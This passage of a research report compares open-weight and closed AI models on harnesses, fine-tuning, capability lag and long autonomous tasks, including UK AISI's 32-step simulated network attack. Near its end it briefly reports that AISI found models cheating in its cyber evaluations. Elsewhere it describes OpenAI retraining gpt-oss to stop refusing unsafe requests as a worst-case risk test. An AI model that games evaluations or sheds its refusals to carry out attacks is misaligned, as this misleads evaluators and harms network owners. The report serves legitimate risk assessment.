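| MiniMax M2 (open-weight) | 45.8 | **54.4** | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 (open-weight) | 33.6 | **44.2** | 36.0 |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that closed models do best in their makers' own harnesses rests almost entirely on Claude's gain of 20.5 points. They tested only two closed models in such harnesses, and the other, GPT-5.2, gained 1.3 points. That gain means little with ten scenarios, since a single scenario going from full marks to zero would move the average by ten points.

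The test included no harness made by the open-weight models' own developers, and these models did best in different harnesses. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax M2 gained 10.6 and 8.6 points in Anthropic's harness, possibly because their developers had trained them to work with it. Kimi K2 Thinking did worse in both commercial harnesses. It scored almost the same as Claude Opus 4.5 in AgencyBench's harness but almost 27 points lower in Anthropic's. The gap measured between an open-weight and a closed model in a single harness can therefore be due mostly to the harness.

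In the benchmark, a simulated user also tells the agent which criteria it missed when an attempt falls short. After a second round of this feedback, Kimi K2 Thinking reached a score of 60% in 25.0% of scenarios, up from 6.3%. GPT-5.2 rose from 28.1% to 53.1%, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 9.4%. Specific feedback therefore helps some models a lot, though a real user would have to find the faults without the marking criteria the simulated user had.

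Ergo works with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, the open-source program OpenCode and Amazon's own Kiro, according to Business Standard. Its scores in each are unconfirmed. A company could run the same 30 or so jobs in two of these programs, choose the better one, and then check that choice on new jobs, because part of the winner's lead in a small trial is usually luck.

### Fine-tuning for a profession

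A company can also change the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, it collects good examples of its work, such as complete valuation records, and trains the model to reproduce the steps. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning needs no expert demonstrations, but it needs reliable scoring. If the scoring program accepts a neat memo that wrongly uses last year's revenue, the model learns to write neat memos without learning to use the right figures.

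Retraining every parameter of Ergo the usual way would require about 16 bytes of working data per parameter, or 17.6 terabytes in total. A method called LoRA needs less because it leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each chosen grid of weights. For an 8,000-by-8,000 grid, a full update has 64 million numbers. LoRA replaces it with the product of an 8,000-by-16 grid and a 16-by-8,000 grid, which together have 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

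Amazon's figures suggest that post-training makes a large difference. Mint reports that, before post-training, Ergo predicted unseen program code almost exactly as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro (0.1559 against 0.1564, where lower is better). Yet the finished Kimi model scores 17 points higher than Ergo on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and seven points lower on AI SWE.

Two cases compare a model's performance on long tasks before and after further training. The small Qwen model in *Marathoner* improved on five benchmarks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed ten more of the 122 jobs in Agents' Last Exam than K3 did. Both are weak guides to what an accounting firm could achieve, because AI developers did the training, the training covered a much broader range of work than one profession's, and the 122 jobs are public. It is unconfirmed whether either model lost other abilities. There is also no confirmed long-task comparison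 between Composer, the software company Cursor's coding model, and the open-weight model it is built on.

A firm would therefore have to measure the effect itself. It should set aside whole clients or projects for the test, because tasks based on the same files share many answers. Suppose the original model passes 20 of 50 such jobs and the fine-tuned model passes 25, including nine that the original failed, but fails four that the original passed. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four, so the firm would need to test more jobs before relying on the gain.

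The four broken jobs deserve as much attention as the nine repaired ones. Narrow training can damage abilities the examples don't use, so a model trained only on valuations may get worse at writing code or following unusual instructions. It can also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The firm can detect such losses only by running both the old and new models on other kinds of work, including jobs where it expects no change.

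## How many months open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates published in 2026 put the leading open-weight models from just over one month to about eight months behind closed ones. This lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. It affects how long a company might have to wait if today's open-weight models are too weak for a job. The estimates differ mainly because they use different tests, few of which involve long tasks.

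When Kimi K3 came out in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that put China six to twelve months behind.

### CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro

In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of only two months.

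CAISI gave V4 nine tests and combined the results using item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. A plain average can't separate the two, since a student with 60% may be weak or may have sat a hard paper. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. For a model with ability *a* and a task with difficulty *d*, the predicted chance of success is

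1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400))

A computer adjusts the abilities and difficulties until the predictions fit the results as closely as possible. The models don't all have to take the same tests, so CAISI could place 35 models on one scale.

This calculation uses the Elo rating formula, with a task as the opponent instead of another model. A lead of *D* points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 10^(*D*/400). GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 has a 10% chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5 has a 61% chance under this formula.

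CAISI converted V4's score into a lag by checking when the best US models had reached the same level. Those models gained about 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or more than 50 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on V4's score equals about half a month, so random error affects the estimated lag much less than the choice of tests does.

The eight-month figure also relies on a single ability score, which combines small gaps on some tasks with much larger gaps on others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a set of hacking puzzles, V4 scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

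In July, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier. The drop in the gap from eight months to six may not be progress, because the July results don't include ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 had done badly. It is unconfirmed whether CAISI has made a general assessment of any newer open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covered only cyber capabilities.

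### A public and a private coding test

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on the public SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in well-known open-source projects, and on its own private PortBench. The last two columns give each closed model's lead over GLM-5.2 in points on the odds scale.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Lead, SWE-bench Verified | Lead, PortBench |
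|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 138 | 134 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 58 | 278 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 180 | 300 |

Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 grows from 12 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified to 19 on PortBench, but it hardly changes when measured as an odds ratio. The choice of test matters far more in the comparison with GPT-5.5, since GLM-5.2 scores close to it on the public SWE-bench Verified but far below it on the private PortBench. Even Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2, had scored 60% on PortBench in CAISI's earlier evaluation.

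Contamination, where a model's training data contained a test's problems or solutions, could explain some of this. SWE-bench Verified has 489 problems from 12 popular code repositories, and the original fixes are public, so a model may remember a fix instead of working it out. Remembering is much less likely on PortBench because its tasks aren't published.

But contamination can't easily explain the whole pattern. GLM-5.2 scores 34 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.8 scores 26 points lower, and GPT-5.5 only three. If contamination were the only cause, Opus would have to be nearly as contaminated as GLM-5.2. The tests also measure different skills, since PortBench involves rewriting a whole program and SWE-bench Verified involves repairing a fault in an existing one. Comparing old SWE-bench problems with similar new ones would better separate the two explanations.

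Even private tests can leak. CAISI had to send its tasks to cloud services to test the closed models, but not to test GLM-5.2. If any tasks leaked that way, the closed models' developers would be more likely to benefit.

### Objections to CAISI's method

Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that most of V4's deficit comes from three tests. They object that CAISI ran V4 on only part of the hacking test and estimated the rest of its score, that PortBench is private, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

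The results support their claim about the three disputed tests. V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on those tests and by at most seven on the other six. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, and the tests within each area equally. If that weighting applied to the nine tests V4 took, the hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 each made up a fifth of the total and PortBench a tenth, so the three together made up half.

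That doesn't make the result wrong. On four of the other six tests, both models scored 90% or more, which leaves little room for a gap. The unusual scoring of ARC-AGI-2 is also unlikely to explain V4's deficit there, because CAISI scored the other models the same way. The estimated hacking score is a more serious problem, because it carries a fifth of the weight but adds no information beyond the puzzles V4 attempted.

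Brand and Lambert also criticise the simple harness and fixed token budget. They contrast results from tests like this with the successful conversion of Bun, a large program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. They argue that each model should run in the harness it works best with.

PortBench's budget of one million weighted tokens wasn't tiny. Weighted tokens count output in full and heavily discount text the harness sends again. By that measure, an average attempt at SWE-Marathon would use at least two-thirds of the budget, although the longest attempts would far exceed it. Better harnesses could also help closed models more than open ones, as Anthropic's harness did for Claude Opus 4.5 in the AgencyBench experiment.

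CAISI does not appear to have replied directly, but it had already stated in the evaluation that it chose its set of tests in advance. This answers any suspicion that it picked tests on which V4 did badly, though the set could still be unrepresentative. The two critics also disagree about the true gap between open-weight and closed models, which Brand thinks is smaller than Lambert does.

### Shorter estimates from other indices

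Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones in general capability by about four months, half of CAISI's estimate for V4 that month. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and CAISI's estimate both use item response theory, so the difference probably comes mainly from the tests and how each organisation ran them. Brand and Lambert read the index as showing a gap of three to seven months since DeepSeek-R1's release.

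Kimi K3's estimated lag depended even more on the index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, July 2026) calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on ECI. Each range comes from the closed models just above and just below Kimi's score. Kimi did well on agent tasks and short coding problems, which made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. It was weaker at mathematics, where it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on the FrontierMath test. scaling01 calculated Kimi's preliminary ECI score from early results.

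The blog post *On Kimi K3* by thezvi gives a median guess of six months for the gap, partly because Kimi K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

One estimate seems to address long tasks directly. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months. Mozilla estimated that in September closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and that open-weight models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months.

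However, METR had published no horizon for an open-weight model since Kimi K2 Thinking's 58 minutes in November 2025. At Mozilla's growth rate, that figure would reach about five and a half hours by September, roughly what a 4.4-month lag implies. The estimate may therefore be little more than a projection from older models. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

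The lag is longer for models that most organisations could run themselves. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best model that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below it.

### Lag at release and lag today

A model's lag also depends on the day of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which was designed to keep them comparable over time.

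Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because a released model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. Ergo scored 323 and was 175 days behind Claude Fable 5 at release, and 177 days behind two days later.

The table shows the estimates at release, with Raschka's converted to months.

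| Open-weight model | Lag at release | Tests or index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months | Progress Index | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | CAISI's tests | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI's tests | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months | Intelligence Index | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1 months | Progress Index | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months | ECI, preliminary | scaling01 |
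| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months | Progress Index | Raschka |
| Ergo | 5.7 months | Progress Index | Raschka |

Lag at release better measures how quickly open-weight developers catch up, while lag today is more useful for choosing a model. Neither measures how many points ahead the best closed model is. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi. Kimi's lag would still have been 93 days if Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 500.

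Both measures are also backward-looking. A company that wants a downloadable model that matches today's best closed one needs a forecast of how long that will take. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would take 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, about twice the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3. Projections based on the faster-improving Chinese companies gave just under nine months.

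Public release dates understate the closed developers' lead. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, but its employees had access to a version from 24 February, six weeks earlier. If Anthropic held Fable 5.1 privately for as long, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release would have been about 106 days instead of 64. Open-weight developers hold models back too. Moonshot must have had K3.1 Pro before it began selling access, and it released the weights later still. Calculating exactly how much longer the true lag is would require both companies' internal dates.

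### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 to 47

Kimi K3.1 Pro's reported score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index fell from 55 in October to 47 by December because the index had changed. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 with version 5, on which Kimi scored 46. The later rise to 47 may come from a small update, since the current version is 5.0.1, but this is unconfirmed. Raschka's online gallery of models lists scores from the old and new versions separately.

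The new version widened Kimi's gap to Claude Opus 5.5, the leader at the time, from 3 points to 12. Questions that are private or have hidden answers now make up 60% of the index, which reduces the benefit of training on the tests. But Artificial Analysis also changed the subjects. It removed GDPval-AA, where Kimi was almost level with Opus, and gave 15% of the weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, where Kimi trailed by 25 points in Moonshot's own results. That test alone would account for almost 4 of the 12 points, and greater secrecy can't explain those points because the test's tasks are public.

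FrontierCode 2.0, another new test with a weight of 15%, measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. A change that fails any essential check gets zero, according to 杨's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, slightly above the closed Gemini 4 Argon's 25.7%, and Kimi scored 25.5%. The larger gap on the full index therefore doesn't mean that open-weight models trail every closed model on its coding tests.

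The size of the gap also depended on which models counted as open-weight. Kimi's weights weren't available on 27 October, and the best models whose weights were, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus. Eight days later Moonshot released Kimi's weights, and the gap shrank to 12 points. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that week that the gap had narrowed. That was true in that people could now download a stronger model, even though the new index had just made Kimi look weaker.

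By late November the gap was 18 points, because Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The article forecasts that Chinese models could fall nine months behind as they lose access to advanced chips and to closed models' outputs for training.

### What a lag means for long tasks

Most of these estimates depend largely on short tasks. Only three of the nine tests CAISI gave V4 involve agent work, and together they have 40% of the weight. PortBench, the closest of them to a long project, has 10%. Agent tasks make up more of the current Artificial Analysis index, but only AA-Briefcase is built around multi-week projects. Artificial Analysis added it in September and now gives it a weight of 15%, but even in this test the agent starts each task afresh.

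The lag can vary widely with the kind of work. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1 on a set of school mathematics problems, slightly better than GPT-5, which was three months older. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 56.2, well below the 66.7 of Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older. On METR's tasks, some of which take a person hours, it only matched a model released nine months earlier. The UK's AISI found that the lag varied less in cyber work, from four to five months on narrow tasks to about seven on a long simulated attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

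The lag isn't always longer on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed as many jobs as Claude Opus 5.5, which came out 43 days before Kimi's weights. That lag is shorter than Kimi's 64-day lag on the Progress Index. But the exam has so few tasks that if Kimi had passed one fewer, it would have tied with GPT-6 Astra instead, and the lag would have been 62 days.

If open-weight models trail closed ones by as much on long tasks as they do in general, the effect on their time horizons can be roughly calculated. scaling01 notes that time horizons for software tasks double about every four months. At that rate, a model four months behind the best closed model would have half its time horizon, and one eight months behind would have a quarter. The table uses the steepness of Kimi K2 Thinking's METR curve for both models.

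| Lag | Open-weight model's horizon, relative to the closed model's | Success where the closed model succeeds 50% of the time | Success where the closed model succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% | 42% | 75% |
| 4 months | 50% | 35% | 68% |
| 6 months | 35% | 29% | 62% |
| 8 months | 25% | 23% | 54% |

Suppose a firm gives agents tasks that the best closed model completes 80% of the time. If checking and redoing failures takes as much effort as in the earlier METR example, the closed model would save 55% of the work. An open-weight model four months behind would save 43%, and one eight months behind would save 29%.

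## A simulated network attack as a test of long autonomous work

Most of those lag estimates rest on short tasks, but the UK's AISI has tested the same open-weight models on both short security tasks and a very long one, "The Last Ones", in which an agent has to attack a simulated company network from beginning to end. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks, but only matched one almost seven months older in the simulation. Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2 and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

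### Why AISI built a whole network

Security evaluators often test models with puzzles that require breaking into a small system and retrieving hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that even the expert-level puzzles test single skills, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines and can take people days or weeks. A model could be good at every kind of step and still fail to connect them.

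Experts built a network of about 20 machines in four sections and deliberately left weaknesses in it. The agent starts with basic access and must complete 32 consecutive steps to gain control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

The design suits the study of long tasks in general because an agent can't skip a hard step and earn credit for an easier one later, and testers can see exactly how far each attempt got. AISI normally runs each model ten times, so the results show both how often a model finishes and how far it gets on average. Few of the office and software tests have published results for both.

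Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, almost four times the average for SWE-Marathon. Models keep advancing as they use more tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million, so its score partly depends on when AISI stopped it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) treats the simulation as one task with 32 milestones. In the runs it analysed, the agent learned whether it had finished but got no feedback on partial progress.

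### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in July

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with older closed ones. The short test had 70 tasks, and each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's unpublished 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months.

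The short tasks might be too easy to separate the models, since 43 of the 70 are at the two lowest of four difficulty levels. But GLM-5.2 kept up at all four levels, and both open-weight models matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens. In its own evaluation, CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed US models. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, rates DeepSeek V4 Pro lower than AISI did, placing it somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

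Both open-weight models were further behind in the simulation. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model for such work. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months, and AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better.

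The comparison between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 is the most useful one for judging long tasks, because the two were about equal on the short tasks and those results did not predict the gap between them in the simulation. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Opus 4.6 went on to reach step 16 on average.

AISI regards the longer lag as weaker evidence than the shorter one because its tests include many short tasks but only a few simulations. It also did no special tuning for the open-weight models, and expects this lowered their results slightly. The effect could be larger on long runs. In the AgencyBench experiment, changing only the harness moved Kimi K2 Thinking's score by almost 13 points.

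The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, whose prices may differ. Someone could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt, but that would achieve little if it got stuck at the same place every time.

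### Kimi K3's ten attempts

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before its weights came out. They called the results preliminary, and Kimi's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Within the usual token limit, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. According to The Decoder, an AISI chart from the same month shows GPT-5.6 Sol leading Claude Mythos 5 and the other models. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and the testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, so refusals are unlikely to explain the gap.

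The gap of 11.5 steps amounts to a modest lag in months. Kimi K3's average is just above the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, from February, and below the 22 that Claude Mythos Preview managed when Anthropic announced it in April. Kimi K3 was therefore between about three and a half and six months behind when its weights were released, a shorter lag than GLM-5.2's in the same simulation. The gap in steps is large because closed models advanced very quickly in the meantime.

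### Average progress and completion

Agents with the same average progress can have very different completion rates. In a 32-step attack, an agent that always stops after step 16 never finishes, but it has the same average as one that finishes half the time and otherwise fails at the first step. Kimi K3 completed 170 steps in ten attempts. Its one complete run accounts for 32 of them, so the other nine attempts averaged about 15.

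The average can be compared with what it would imply if every step were equally hard. If an agent has the same chance *p* of getting through each step, and its attempt ends at the first step it can't complete, the expected number of completed steps is

*p* + *p*² + … + *p*³²

and the chance of finishing is *p*³². An average of 17 requires a *p* of about 95.8%, which gives a 25% chance of finishing. The last row of the table assumes that the 28.5 average comes from the two models that finished six and seven times.

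| Model | Average steps | Attempts finished | 95% confidence interval for finishing | Chance of finishing if all steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.25–44.5% | 25% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 46% |
| Best US models, July | 28.5 | 13 of 20 | 41–85% | 80% |

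Every model finished less often than its average would suggest. Any one of these shortfalls could be chance, but together they suggest that the later steps are harder for agents than the early ones. The later tasks may demand more skill, agents may get worse as a run goes on, and some attempts may have run out of tokens. A model that completes half the steps is therefore less than halfway to finishing reliably.

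Whether the average number of steps completed or the completion rate matters more depends on the use. A half-finished spreadsheet model may be worthless to a bank, but an intruder halfway through a company's network may already have reached something valuable. The average also lets evaluators detect progress before any model finishes. The completion rate is the relevant figure for whether an agent can complete a long job on its own, but it is less certain than the average.

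### How little one success in ten establishes

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.25% to 44.5% for its success rate. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true value at least 95% of the time. Kimi K3 might finish this simulation almost half the time, or it might finish so rarely that its one success was lucky.

The pass@*k* formula applies directly here because all ten attempts were at the same task, unlike an average over different tasks. If Kimi's true success rate is 10%, it would need 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of finishing at least once. It would need four attempts if the true rate is at the top of the interval, and about 900 if it is at the bottom. At a true rate of 10%, the chance of finishing three times in a row would be one in a thousand.

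Ten attempts are enough to show that Kimi K3 finished less reliably than the best closed models, which together finished 13 of 20. If Kimi had the same chance of finishing, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The results can't show that Kimi was more reliable than Opus 4.6, which had no successes in ten attempts, or less reliable than the April version of Mythos Preview, which had three.

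Closed models' completion rates are uncertain too. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six times, compared with three for the older version. With so few attempts, two identical models that each finish about half the time would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", gave better evidence of improvement, because the newer version finished it in three of ten attempts and the older version never did.

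More attempts would give a more precise estimate of Kimi's success rate on this particular network. Ten successes in 100, for example, would narrow the interval to between 5% and 18%. But repeated runs of the same simulation can't show whether Kimi would do much better or worse on a different network.

Completing a 20-hour task once does not mean Kimi K3 has a 20-hour time horizon, which would require finishing about half of a varied set of such tasks.

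### Missing skill or a lost plan

AISI warns that the record of an attempt doesn't show why an agent stalled. The agent may have lacked the security skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of its findings and its goal. Only losing track would be a weakness at long tasks in general.

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps once, so it doesn't completely lack any skill the attack requires. Its nine failures must have come from doing some step unreliably, losing the plan or running out of tokens. GLM-5.2 never finished, so a missing skill could still explain why it stalled at step 11.

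The other test in the joint assessment was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Across 41 tasks, Kimi never achieved the most serious outcome, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi was far behind on a specialised skill that the simulation evidently doesn't require at the same level, so its lag on security work depends heavily on which skill a test needs, apart from any effect of the test's length.

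A more direct experiment would start GLM-5.2 at step 12, with a short, accurate summary of everything an agent should have learned by then. If it continued easily, the length of the earlier run was probably the problem. If it stalled at the same place, it probably lacks the skill to get past it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro would make another useful comparison. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed security-related material from the model's training but kept its general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own security test, which was higher than its predecessor but lower than the 90.5% scored by a similar version without the filtering. Nobody had independently verified these figures when Moonshot announced them. If K3.1 Pro is better than K3 at long projects but stalls earlier in AISI's simulation, the likely reason would be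 missing security knowledge.

AISI's list of publications, whose newest entries date from 26 October, includes no test of Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3. Yet Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 capable enough at security work to hold back its weights for two weeks. It is unconfirmed whether AISI has tested either model since 26 October, or whether CAISI has.

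### No defenders and a clear goal

The simulated network has no defensive software, no staff trying to stop the intruder, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. In a well-defended company, a clumsy action at step 5 could end the attempt, so an agent that often blunders and recovers would do much worse than its step count suggests. Cheap repeated attempts would also help less, because each failure could alert the defenders. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself, once someone directs it to and gives it access.

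The experts who built the network also made sure that the attack could be completed. Real intruders and most professionals with a difficult project don't have that guarantee.

The step counts given here also need caution because AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It is unconfirmed whether the cheating affected any of these counts.

AISI says its results support no conclusions about other kinds of work. That is sensible, because an attack favours agents by giving them quicker feedback than most office jobs do. An agent that tries to break into a machine usually finds out at once whether it has succeeded, whereas the agent that copied last year's revenue into a valuation had no immediate sign of its mistake. A model could therefore complete a 32-step attack and still be unreliable at an audit of the same length.

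### Epoch AI's estimate for cyber

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a version of Epoch's capabilities index built from security tests. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this estimate to 16 October. The lag is longer than the four months Epoch had estimated for general capability in May.

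The lag is also at the upper end of AISI's range, but that may be because of the end date used to measure it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare today's best open-weight model with closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that they measure the lag up to October. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.3's weights in late August, about seven weeks earlier. Measured up to then, the lag would be about five months, in the middle of the range AISI found for GLM-5.2.

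The two estimates may share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. According to jc-aiwiki (2026), a set of notes on an Epoch analysis from June, the index combined about 15 tests, including AISI's simulations. Most of the others measured the ability to build individual exploits. Epoch's figure therefore mainly reflects narrower security tasks, and it can't show whether open-weight models fall further behind when they have to carry out a whole attack.

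## What long-task performance implies for releasing weights

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights before most outsiders can test the model, and can't take the weights back afterwards. An agent that usually fails may still be dangerous to release, because someone who misuses it can often tolerate failures that a business can't. OpenAI and Moonshot have each described what they did about misuse before a release, and their approaches were very different.

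### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Anyone can retrain a downloaded model, so a test of the published version may understate what it could do after a malicious user retrained it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained a near-final version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a skilled adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

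The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general abilities. They then trained it further on each subject. They compared it with three open-weight models and o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level when it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm.

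In biology, the retrained model did better than the original, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored below o3 on the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

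In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The gain on professional-level hacking puzzles was within the margin of error, and o3 scored higher. Without hints, no model succeeded on any of the five small simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from weak general agent skills. The agents wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon.

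These are much the same faults that cause failures in office and software work, so poor performance on long tasks limited what gpt-oss could do in an attack. But a developer that fixes them to improve a model's ordinary work will probably make it better at attacks too.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. Its test has limits, some of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. The training sets were small, the harness was simple, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. On the other hand, OpenAI retrained only its own model, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's capability relative to the other open-weight models. The conclusion also dates from August 2025, and less than a year later Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack without help.

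### Moonshot's removal of security data

Moonshot AI reported that its new model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept ordinary coding tasks.

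The company then measured the effect of the filtering on an internal test, which Metro Libre identifies as xdev-bench-hard. The agent gets three attempts to turn each recently disclosed flaw in programs such as the Linux kernel into a working attack. The released model succeeded on 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering.

The filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. This is a real drop in performance, but a user might recover most of it by making more attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the filtered model would succeed on about 43% of single attempts and the unfiltered one on about 54%. The filtered model would then reach 89% after four attempts and 94% after five. Extra attempts would help much less if the filtering removed knowledge that certain tasks require, and the two scores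 alone aren't enough to tell whether it did.

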